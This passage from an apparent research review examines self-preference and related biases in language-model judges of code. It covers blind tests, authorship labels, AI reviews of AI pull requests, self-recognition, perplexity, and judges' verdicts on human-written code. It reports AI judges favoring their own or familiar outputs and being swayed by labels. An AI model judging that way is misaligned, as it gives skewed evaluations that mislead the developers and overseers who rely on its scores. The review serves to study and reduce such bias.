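def fee(v0, v1):
    for v2, v3, v4 in RULES:
        if v0 < v2:
            return v3 if v1 else v4
```

Every solution by the five models kept the same pass or fail result on its tests. Many pairs of solutions became identical and dropped out. Barkhordar and Thapa then repeated the blind test for three of the four pairs of authors, leaving out GPT-5.

| *X* and *Y* | Pairs left | *X* judges | *Z* judges | *Y* judges | *X*'s component | *Y*'s component | Combined |
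|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, DeepSeek | 184 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 43.5% | −1.1 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Haiku, Gemini | 202 | 57.4% | 55.4% | 57.9% | +2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 219 | 44.3% | 42.5% | 40.2% | +1.8 | +2.3 | +4.1 |

No component was statistically significant. Claude's preference for its own code over DeepSeek's fell from 11.8 points to −1.1. The remaining combined 4.3 points amount to eight of 184 pairs, too few to tell a small self-preference from chance.

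The two tables also show a larger effect unrelated to self-preference. All three judges preferred Claude's solutions to DeepSeek's on the original code, but chose them less than half the time on normalized code. DeepSeek's code also gained against Gemini's after normalization. Part of the change may come from the pairs that dropped out. But the judges apparently all favored documented code, and this affected their votes at least as much as any judge's preference for its own model's code.

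### Recognizing one's own code

A judge might favor its own code because it recognizes the code as its own. Barkhordar and Thapa tested this with three further tasks, in which a model had to pick its own solution from a pair, decide whether a single solution was its own, or identify which of two solutions a named model had written.

When shown a single solution and asked whether they had written it, the models did little better than guessing. Barkhordar and Thapa averaged each model's accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other models' code, so guessing would score 50%. The five models scored between 49% and 58% on MBPP and two other sets of Python problems. GPT-5 never labeled a program as its own, while Grok and Gemini labeled most programs as theirs.

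When shown pairs of solutions, most models picked the longer and better documented program as their own. Across 14 combinations, the success rate correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Claude Haiku picked out its own solution 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek's but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5's. GPT-5 recognized its own code against Grok's 81.9% of the time, and 45.2% of the time after normalization.

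A simple classifier trained on the normalized programs could still separate GPT-5's from Grok's with 93.9% accuracy, but the language models did not use the differences it relied on. They also misjudged how other models write code. When asked which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, GPT-5.3-Codex was right 7.8% of the time, because it attributed the documented solution to Claude and Opus had hardly ever written docstrings. These results make it unlikely that Claude Haiku's preference came from recognizing its own code.

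The blind test is small for how much depends on it. It covers four pairs of authors, one set of exercises, one prompt and solutions that average 7 to 20 lines. Each judge saw each pair of solutions once. GPT-5 was the only flagship model, so the test doesn't show whether larger Claude models have the same preferences as Haiku. No judge compared code from another model in its family with code from a model outside it, so family preference in code remains untested. With about 250 pairs, even a combined difference of 4.7 points was not statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a preference of a few points.

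### When the prompt names the author

Telling a judge who wrote a program can also affect its judgment. In the blind test, the judge was given only the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues kept the code the same and changed the claims about it in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues used CodeJudgeBench, a set of 5,352 pairs in which one candidate is correct and the other is wrong. The candidates are programs written from a description in 2,103 pairs, repairs of a faulty program in 2,409, and unit tests in 840. Zhao and colleagues added a note to the prompt that described candidate A as "Generated by your own model family in a prior run" and candidate B as the work of a different system, regardless of who had written them. They tested eleven other influences separately, such as a famous model's name or praise for the tone of an answer.

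The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and an OpenAI model that the paper calls only "GPT". If a judge favors its own model family, the label should raise its accuracy when A is correct and lower it when B is correct. The table shows accuracy without and with the label.

| Judge | Correct candidate | Writing code | Repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | A | 67.5% → 67.4% | 74.4% → 73.6% | 58.4% → 55.5% |
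| Qwen3-4B | B | 75.4% → 73.9% | 79.8% → 79.2% | 71.1% → 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | A | 61.0% → 63.5% | 67.4% → 67.4% | 62.4% → 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | B | 44.3% → 46.2% | 49.3% → 46.3% | 38.0% → 40.0% |
| GPT | A | 80.0% → 79.9% | 82.9% → 82.1% | 77.5% → 74.5% |

The judges did not show the expected preference for code credited to their own family, and on unit tests both chose it slightly less often. Averaged over the two positions, the label crediting candidate A to the judge's family moved Qwen3-4B's choices towards A by 0.7 points on writing code, and away from it by 0.1 points on repair and 2.5 points on unit tests. It moved Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's choices towards A by 0.3 points on writing code and 1.5 points on repair, and away from it by 3.7 points on unit tests.

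Notes of this kind could sway the judges. When the prompt said that A communicated in a confident and constructive tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose A in about 92% of the code-writing pairs, whether A was right or wrong. Using the name of a famous model, AlphaCode2, shifted its choices towards A by about 5 points on the same task.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct candidate in position A, to save money, so readers cannot tell from the GPT row whether the model trusted the label or its accuracy changed in general. The change in GPT's overall accuracy also equals the change in Qwen3-4B's to the second decimal place for all eleven notes on all three tasks. Two different models would not produce 33 identical changes by chance, so the GPT figures should not count as independent evidence until someone explains the match.

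Qwen3-4B gave a valid verdict on only 44% of the pairs. That leaves about 340 pairs for unit tests, few enough that chance alone can move the accuracy by two or three points. Zhao and colleagues also gave every pair to each judge twice, with the same prompt, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. The next table shows that rate, again without the label and then with it.

| Judge | Writing code | Repair | Unit tests |
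|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% → 82.4% | 91.4% → 90.9% | 70.6% → 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% → 58.7% | 65.8% → 67.1% | 50.4% → 57.2% |
| GPT | 85.1% → 83.3% | 92.6% → 92.9% | 69.9% → 72.2% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts on unit tests agreed with each other about half the time, which is close to random. The label made them more consistent by almost 7 points but no more accurate. A judge may give the same verdict twice because the same irrelevant cue influenced it both times.

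Larger models judging matters of taste do react to such labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, repeatedly choose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences as ingredients for a story, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference was 0.003 points after adjustments for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and with all ten judges self-preference was 0.18 points.

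Chae and colleagues then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was their own or came from another language model. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 when labeled as their own and 4.50 when labeled as another model's. Selections by other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same labels. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, and the true author made almost no difference.

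The label may have mattered so much more for story ingredients because they have no right answer, whereas every pair in CodeJudgeBench has one. The size of the judges may matter too. Judging the readability of code is closer to judging a story than to spotting a bug, so a large judge might well react to a label when judging readability. Neither experiment tested this, since neither put an authorship label on two equally correct programs.

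### AI reviews of AI pull requests

Judges also review AI-written code in real software projects. On GitHub, which hosts such projects, a developer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which others can review before the change becomes part of the project. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 for pull requests that an AI agent had opened and an AI product had reviewed. They identified the products by their account names and by standard lines the products leave in the text.

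Of 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269; some had both. Almost all of these reviews are recent. In the first quarter of 2025, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted 40 pull requests with a same-product review and 57 with a cross-product one. By the third quarter, the counts were 57,080 and 25,492.

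These groups are based on products, not companies or models, so Google's Jules and Gemini Code Assist count as different products. Only 117 of the 45,269 cross-product cases involve two products from one company, so grouping by company would give much the same result. Models are a bigger problem. One product may run several models and two products may share one, so a same-product review may involve two models and a cross-product review only one.

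Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured how many comments the reviewer wrote, what kind they were and how soon the review began. Four products appear often enough as both author and reviewer, and three of them wrote more comments on their own pull requests.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, other products | Comments per pull request, own product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
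| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The gap in comment counts is not evidence that a product reviews its own code more leniently, as one might expect from self-preference, or more strictly. The gap comes mostly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments. A comment may be a complaint, a minor suggestion or a mistake, and a review may be longer only because the change is longer.

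The other measures have similar problems. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, labeled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions to restructure working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. But the two agents may have written different code or worked on different projects. Reviews began after a median of 4.7 minutes when the same product wrote and reviewed the code, compared with 1.2 minutes when another product reviewed it. But Copilot, a slow reviewer, dominates the same-product group, and usable times exist for only 31.9% of that group.

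Researchers can't use public records to separate a reviewer's preference from the effects of the change's size, the programming language, the project or the product's settings, or to tell which pull requests contained real defects. To address this, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment in which known models review equivalent changes with planted defects and with the authorship hidden.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, ran a controlled experiment that comes part of the way. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent problems from programming contests. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running them, and returned a final program. The prompt did not name the author. Hidden tests gave these pass rates:

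| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing drafts, so it did not simply accept its own mistakes. Claude, the better programmer on these problems, repaired 26 of the same 33. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failing drafts. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs but only 6 of its own 83, which is the result that looks most like bias. However, ability could explain the whole difference, because Claude had solved many problems that GPT-5.5 had not, and a reviewer that can't solve a problem may "correct" a solution it can't follow.

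### Hidden authors, normalized code and mixed panels

Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort and prevents judges from reacting to a label, but it does little about preferences based on the text itself. In the medical setting of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked their own answers more favorably than an outside panel did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

Names can also reveal who wrote the code. In an early version of one recognition task, Barkhordar and Thapa listed the two authors in the same order as their solutions, and the judges scored between 86% and 99% in eight of ten runs. Pull requests often contain a line that credits the agent, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found many of their pull requests by looking for such lines. A team that wants a blind review has to remove these lines first.

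Normalization had the largest measured effect on code, reducing Claude Haiku's preference over DeepSeek from 11.8 points to zero. Barkhordar and Thapa removed all the cues at once, so their results don't show which of them mattered. The method suits a judge of correctness but not a judge of readability, because good names and useful comments are part of what makes code readable. It also keeps a program's structure, including the fee table and the chain of conditions, so a judge can still be biased against unusual control flow.

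The remaining remedy is a panel of judges from several model families. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 artifacts and compared ways of using two reviews. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer rather than from variety. Song also measured missed errors, not favoritism.

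To reduce favoritism, a panel can bar each judge from scoring its own output, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does. Judges can still favor output from other models in their family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this preference in GPT and Claude judges, though on general text rather than code, so a panel of three models from one company would be a weak safeguard.

The votes on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek give a rough idea of how well a panel can reduce bias. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's solution in an average of 67.6% of the original pairs, or 63.8% without Claude's votes. Claude's self-preference of nearly 12 points thus shrinks to about 4 in a panel of three, and disappears if Claude's votes are excluded. On the normalized pairs, the same three judges chose Claude's solution only 46.7% of the time. Some of that fall reflects the lost pairs, but much of it probably reflects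 the judges' shared preference for documentation, which averaging their votes does not remove.

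## Why familiar code may score higher

A preference for docstrings explains Claude Haiku's verdicts in one experiment, but not why judges in general might favor text that resembles their own. Researchers have proposed two explanations, both first tested on prose with models that are now old. The first is that a judge recognizes its own output and favors it for that reason. The second is that a judge favors any text it can predict well (text with low perplexity), which usually includes its own. Disguising the author would remove a bias based on recognition, but not a preference for predictable code. Training on the judge's scores could pass that preference on to the models that write code.

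The explanations predict different results. If recognition is the cause, a judge that gets better at recognizing its own code should favor it more, and it should have no preference between two equally good programs by other authors. If predictability is the cause, the judge should favor the more predictable of those two programs and score its own code no higher than equally predictable code from someone else.

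### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested the first explanation on news summaries. They took 1,000 articles with human-written summaries from each of two collections, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize the articles too. They then showed each model its own summary beside another one and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from those written by people, but not from those written by the other models.

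Panickssery and colleagues changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized themselves by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on the recognition question, with examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect on the other.

Judges chose the summaries the models wrote after training over the old ones slightly less than half the time, so better writing probably doesn't explain the models' preference for their own summaries. To test whether any further training would produce the link between recognition and preference, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. These copies showed the same linear relationship. The researchers also swapped the names attached to the summaries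 in the prompt. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labeled with their own name, whoever had written it. On the other collection, and for Llama 2 on both, the swap made no clear difference.

Panickssery and colleagues say their results are initial evidence and do not prove the cause. They had no independent measure of quality, so some of the preference may have been deserved. A feature such as length could also explain both answers. Both questions ask for a "1" or a "2" about the same pair of summaries, so a model trained to answer with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes.

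Later studies often failed to find that models could recognize their own output. Barkhordar and Thapa cite Davidson and colleagues (2024), who found no consistent self-recognition across ten models and concluded that models that appeared to succeed were picking the answer they rated best. On that account, a model's preference for an answer makes it appear to recognize its own work, rather than recognition causing the preference. In their own tests on code, Barkhordar and Thapa traced most apparent recognition to surface features such as length and docstrings.

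### Predictability

The perplexity formula from the introduction amounts to multiplying the probabilities of the *N* tokens, inverting the product and taking the *N*th root. The table shows this calculation for a fragment of each fee function, using invented probabilities and counting each word or symbol as one token.

| Fragment | Probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `elif age < 65` | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.2025 | 1.49 |
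| `for below, member_fee` | 0.1, 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |

Much of the difference comes from the name `below`, which has a probability of 0.02. Replacing it with a name that has a probability of 0.5 would cut the second figure from 10 to about 4.5 without changing what the program does.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* traces self-preference to perplexity. Its data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared the answers of two models. Eight of those models judged the same pairs. The researchers scored each judge by how much more often it agreed with people when they preferred its answer than when they preferred the rival's:

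$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival}\mid\text{people prefer rival})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its own answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer (42.4%). The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the highest score of the eight models.

A perfectly fair judge could get nearly the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people vote for the worse answer in a random 10% of cases. They then vote for GPT-4's answer 820 times and the rival's 180 times, and half of those 180 votes are mistakes. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with 98.8% of the first group of votes and 50% of the second. Its score is the difference, 0.49.

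The perplexity test is more informative. The researchers measured how predictable each answer in a pair was to the judge, grouped the pairs by the difference in predictability, and compared the judge's choices in each group with people's. Most judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four of the six tested did so more strongly than people. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. Each judge's own answers were on average more predictable to it than other answers, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

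GPT-4 was not among the six because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values. They added several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, and these also favored low-perplexity answers more than people did. But grouping answers by perplexity does not control for length or other features, so something correlated with predictability could be the cause.

In one comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were asked to list some blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 chose its own when judging the two. The paper suggests that advanced models may favor answers that follow the policies they were trained on. *Beyond the Surface* later reported that self-preference is influenced by both the style of the answers and the data from the last stage of the judge's training. This is consistent with judges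 favoring familiar text, but it does not show that perplexity in particular is the cause.

### A preference that perplexity does not explain

If low perplexity were the whole cause, it should also explain judges' other preferences. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* for a preference between human languages. They used 11,478 multiple-choice questions, each available in English and 14 other languages. A judge compared a right answer with a wrong one, one in English and the other in another language. Although the prompt included an instruction to disregard the language, most judges still leaned towards the English answer, right or wrong, when the question was in English.

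For one open judge model, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these figures shows that perplexity alone accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Zhou and colleagues then found that a regression predicted preference better when it included the languages as well as the difference in perplexity. The improvement was much smaller for Chinese than for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

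Perplexity explains part of the preference between languages but not all of it, though its true share may be somewhat larger than measured. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's own style so that differences in phrasing wouldn't affect the perplexity figures, and they acknowledge that remaining mismatches in style may have weakened the measured link between perplexity and preference. A judge of code might likewise favor a whole class of programs, such as those with docstrings, for reasons other than their predictability.

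### How perplexity behaves on code

Code is more repetitive than prose. A 2012 study by Hindle and colleagues, cited in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025), found that even a simple statistical model could predict code better than it could predict ordinary text. Programmers reuse the same keywords, loops and phrases, so an unusual construction may stand out more in a program than in an essay.

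Code is also more predictable in some programming languages than in others. Kotti and colleagues measured the perplexity of 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects for 18 models. They sampled the same number of files for each of 14 languages and ranked the languages separately for each model, because raw values from different models are not comparable. Java, Go, C# and PHP generally had the lowest perplexity. Shell, a language for commands and short scripts, had the highest for all 18 models. Python was near the middle, ranking ninth for 12 models. Across the 14 languages, a language's share of the projects used to train LLaMA had no statistically significant relation to its perplexity, so the amount of training data did not clearly explain the order.

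A Shell script can therefore have a higher perplexity than a Java program and still be ordinary Shell. Using perplexity to measure unfamiliar style requires comparing programs in the same language with the same model, and preferably programs written for the same task.

Kotti and colleagues also found that comments slightly raise perplexity, with a median increase per file of 0% to 0.96% depending on the model. Higher perplexity means the code is less predictable, so predictability does not easily explain why the judges in Barkhordar and Thapa's test favored documentation. However, the comparison is loose because Kotti and colleagues used files from public projects, and the docstrings that a model writes for a short exercise may be much more predictable than the comments in those files.

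### Familiar code may be easier for people too

A judge that prefers predictable code may be judging well. One reason is that surprising code is more often wrong. Kotti and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Ray and colleagues found that buggy code was less predictable to language models.

The best defense of a judge that scores familiar code higher is that people also read predictable code more easily. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2020 user study by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan that tested this. Programmers saw snippets that did the same thing but differed in perplexity. They took longer to respond to the less predictable versions and answered questions about them less accurately. This is strong support because the snippets were equivalent and the study measured understanding rather than preference.

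Abdelsalam and colleagues looked for the same link in brain activity. They used 72 pairs of short Java snippets, with one snippet in each pair containing an *atom of confusion*, a small piece of valid code that programmers are known to misread. An example is `3 + V1++`, which adds the old value of `V1` to 3 and then increases `V1` by one. The clean version does this in two statements.

The recordings came from an earlier experiment by Bergum and colleagues, in which 24 programmers of intermediate experience each worked out the results of 72 code snippets while sensors tracked their eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains. Abdelsalam and colleagues measured the electrical signal at the front of the head between 400 and 800 milliseconds after a programmer's eyes landed on the critical piece of code. A stronger signal in that interval is a sign of confusion. For the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B,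 they used the highest perplexity of any token in the same piece of code.

Perplexity was higher in the confusing snippets than in the clean ones. Among the confusing snippets, it also rose with the strength of the brain signal (correlation 0.47), but among the clean snippets the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (0.05). The researchers then reversed the method, using peaks in perplexity to select the code to examine. This located 64% of the known atoms of confusion, and the correlation in clean snippets rose to 0.31. But it flagged almost as many places in the clean snippets (112) as in the confusing ones (115).

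The brain signal may reflect surprise rather than difficulty. In studies of ordinary reading, it appears when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way. The correlation therefore shows that people and the model tend to be surprised by the same code, but a surprised reader may still understand that code at once. The data are also limited, with at most 12 usable recordings for any one atom, and the participants may not represent more experienced programmers.

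### Where predictability and readability part

Predictability is a good guide to code quality when an unusual choice makes the code harder to read without any benefit. In the fee function, a programmer could write `not (age - 18 >= 0)` instead of `age < 18`. The two conditions are equivalent, but the longer one would be less predictable to a model and take a person longer to read. A judge that prefers the shorter condition is right, whatever causes the preference.

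The fee table uses an unusual layout to make prices easier to check, though the layout takes a moment to learn. Perplexity reflects the initial surprise but not the effort saved later. The people who saw confusing Java code gained no such benefit, so their reactions are weak evidence about designs like the fee table.

The two measures would diverge further if the club introduced ten age bands. The chain would need 20 branches and the table ten rows. Each new branch would repeat a pattern from earlier in the function, so most of its tokens would be easy for the model to predict. Because perplexity is an average per token, it could fall as the chain grew, even though a person would have more to read. Mistakes can also be harder to notice in a familiar form. If the programmer had written `elif age <= 65`, the line would look just as ordinary, but a member aged exactly 65 could pay the wrong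 fee.

### Perplexity and the verdicts of code judges

Pombal, Rei and Martins found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that many judges also favor their own programs when they predict test results. Twelve judges predicted whether programs for 177 problems would pass their unit tests, 5,685 in all. For the tests that programs failed, Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge marked them as passed. They divided this error rate on the judge's own programs by its error rate on programs from unrelated model families. A judge without self-preference should have a ratio of about 1.

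The ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was 1.17 for Llama 4 Scout, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's high ratio is partly due to its 97% accuracy. It made so few errors on other models' programs that even a modest error rate on its own programs produced a large ratio. A judge's own failures also come from problems that it found hard, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained when they controlled for difficulty.

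A judge's own programs are probably more predictable to it than other models' programs, so a high ratio does not show why the judge favors them. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. But judges may also identify an output as their own because they rate it highly, as Davidson and colleagues suspected.

The ratio also covers only tests that programs failed, and it measures favoritism towards a judge's own work, not a preference for predictable code in general. No published study appears to have tested whether a judge prefers the program with lower perplexity when given two correct programs by other authors. Such a study would need a judge whose token probabilities are available, and pairs of programs in the same language and of similar length. It would also need programmers to read both programs and answer questions about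 them, because a judge that picks the more predictable program is biased only if people do not find that program easier to understand.

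## How judges treat human-written, renamed and rewritten code

If judges favor familiar code, they may accept correct human-written code less readily than correct model-written code. They should also become stricter when someone gives an ordinary program strange names or an odd structure. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi and colleagues compared judges' verdicts on human and model code with test results, and rewrote some of the functions that the judges had accepted. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added comments, random names and unused code to human-written programs. In both studies the judge saw one program at a time and decided whether it was correct, so position bias played no part.

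### Verdicts compared with test results

Crupi and colleagues used CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems, each with a description, tests and a human-written reference solution. They dropped problems whose reference solution failed the tests and problems whose tests accepted a function that did nothing useful. This left 184 Java and 190 Python problems. Eight models from 2023 wrote solutions: three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, three sizes of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The same models then judged all the solutions and the human references, 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions in total.

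The judge received the description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the code, and reasoned step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4 was the best judge, but its chance-corrected agreement with the tests was only 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python.

To measure bias, the researchers computed a coefficient for each judge and each author. If *I* is the set of functions by one author, *J* is 1 when the judge accepts a function, and *O* is 1 when the function passes its tests, then

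$$\text{bias coefficient}=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}J_i-\sum_{i\in I}O_i}{|I|}.$$

This is the judge's acceptance rate minus the author's pass rate. A positive value means the judge overestimates the author's code. An inaccurate judge can still get zero, for example by rejecting five correct functions and accepting five wrong ones.

The table shows the Java results for the five judges that the researchers considered usable. The second column of figures is the plain average over the other seven models.

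| Judge | Own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |

Only GPT-4 overestimated its own code by significantly more than other models' code, and Crupi and colleagues classed the effect as negligible in size. On average, the other four judges in the table overrated GPT-4's code no more than the rest, so GPT-4's extra 0.15 doesn't seem to come from a quality that makes every judge overrate its code. It could come from GPT-4 missing bugs for the same reason it wrote them. GPT-4 also overrated GPT-3.5's code (0.35), but CodeLlama 13B overrated it more (0.43), so this is poor evidence that GPT-4 favors code from its own model family.

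### Why correct human code gets a negative score

The last column looks like a strong bias against human code. Crupi and colleagues report an average of −0.37 and conclude that judges systematically underestimate code written by people. That average covers all eight judges, including three whose verdicts the researchers dismissed as irrelevant. For the five judges in the table above it is −0.45. (The paper's own table has the labels of these two averages the wrong way round.)

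Much of the contrast follows from how the researchers chose the functions. They kept a problem only if its human solution passed the tests, so *O* is 1 for every human function. The coefficient for human code therefore can't be positive, and it equals minus the share of human functions that the judge wrongly rejected. GPT-4's −0.47 means it rejected 47% of them.

Even a judge that ignores authorship would get a negative coefficient for human code and a positive one for model code. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct functions and 50% of wrong ones. If all 100 human functions are correct, it accepts 80 of them, and the coefficient is −0.20. If only 40 of 100 model functions are correct, it accepts 32 of those and 30 of the wrong ones, 62 in total, and the coefficient is +0.22.

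The same problem affects the significance tests, in which all eight judges showed a "large" difference between their own code and human code. Crupi and colleagues measured this difference with Cliff's delta, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the difference between two acceptance rates, and called values of 0.474 or more large. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 75% of the human functions, so even if it had accepted all of its own code, the difference would have been only 0.25. The tests must therefore have compared the judges' errors (verdict minus test result) rather than their verdicts, and the errors differ between human and model code even for an unbiased judge.

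### Comparing only code that passes

A fair comparison would use only functions that pass the tests. Crupi and colleagues don't report acceptance rates for passing model code, but GPT-4's rate on Java can be calculated from figures they do report. GPT-4 gave a verdict on all 1,405 Java functions, 184 written by people and 1,221 by models. It accepted 72% of all passing functions and 50% of all failing ones. Its average coefficient for the eight models' code, including its own, was 0.28.

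Let *m* be the unknown number of model functions that pass. There are two ways to count GPT-4's acceptances.

1. By author, it accepted 0.53 × 184 ≈ 97.5 human functions. Since the coefficient is acceptances minus passes, divided by the number of functions, it accepted *m* + 0.28 × 1,221 ≈ *m* + 341.9 model functions.
2. By test result, it accepted 0.72 × (184 + *m*) passing functions and 0.50 × (1,221 − *m*) failing ones.

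Setting the two counts equal gives

$$97.5+m+341.9=0.72\,(184+m)+0.50\,(1221-m),$$

so 0.78*m* ≈ 303.6 and *m* ≈ 389. GPT-4 then accepted 0.72 × (184 + 389) ≈ 413 passing functions. People wrote about 98 of these, which leaves 315 of the 389 passing model functions, or 81%.

| Java functions | Number | Accepted by GPT-4 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all passing | 184 | 98 | 53% |
| Model, passing | 389 | 315 | 81% |
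| Model, failing | 832 | 416 | 50% |

This table gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.21, which matches the published value. The least reliable input is the average of 0.28, because it weights the eight models equally although they may have produced different numbers of functions. If the true average were between 0.25 and 0.31, the rate for passing model code would still be between 80% and 82%. It must be above 72% in any case, because 72% is the rate for all passing code, including human-written code, which lowers the rate.

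If GPT-4 had accepted human code at the same rate as passing model code, its coefficient for human code would have been −0.19. The published coefficient of −0.47 therefore overstates the bias, but a gap of 28 percentage points remains. GPT-4 accepted correct human functions hardly more often than model functions that failed their tests. A similar calculation isn't possible for Python because the paper doesn't report the coefficients for human code.

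### Harder problems and unseen project code

The 28-point gap may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than a bias in GPT-4 against the way people write code. The human functions cover all 184 problems, including any that no model solved. The passing model functions cover only problems that at least one model solved, and an easy problem may count up to eight times. GPT-4 may have rejected human solutions to hard problems because it couldn't follow them, and it might have rejected correct model solutions to those problems too.

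Another likely cause is that functions taken from working projects may call helper functions the judge can't see, and the judge may mistake those calls for errors. No more than 80 of the 184 Java functions use only the standard library. If GPT-4 accepted 81% of those 80, an overall rate of 53% would mean that it accepted 31% of the other 104. That rate is low but not implausible for a judge that often rejects code when it can't see the definitions of the functions being called.

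Crupi and colleagues repeated their analyses on the 80 Java and 58 Python functions without outside dependencies. They report that the judges were no more accurate on these functions and that GPT-4 was still the best, but not whether the gap between human and model code remained.

For each judge, they also examined a sample of 15 correct functions that it had rejected. In 33% of these cases the judge had invented a fault, for instance by criticizing a statement that the function didn't contain. In another 19% it had misunderstood a statement. Missing context was a less common cause, which makes it less likely that unseen project code explains the whole gap. But the sample mixes human and model functions and covers all eight judges, so the causes may differ for GPT-4's verdicts on human code.

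The researchers suggest that human code seems less natural to a language model. This is the explanation from predictability, which they did not measure. A better test would compare the human solution with a passing model solution to the same self-contained problem. Crupi and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could try this comparison without running new judges.

In the second experiment, on written summaries of code, the rating scale's upper limit can make a judge seem to favor people instead. Five of the models and the original developers summarized each of 198 functions in a short comment, and nine people rated the summaries from 1 to 5. On how completely the Java summaries covered the code, GPT-4 as a judge overrated the developers' summaries by 0.29 points and its own by 0.13. But people had given GPT-4's summaries an average of 4.68, so a judge could overrate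 them by at most 0.32 on average. The developers' summaries averaged 2.97, so a judge could overrate them by up to 2.03. GPT-4 showed no significant preference for its own summaries on any of the three qualities rated.

### Rewriting functions that the judge had accepted

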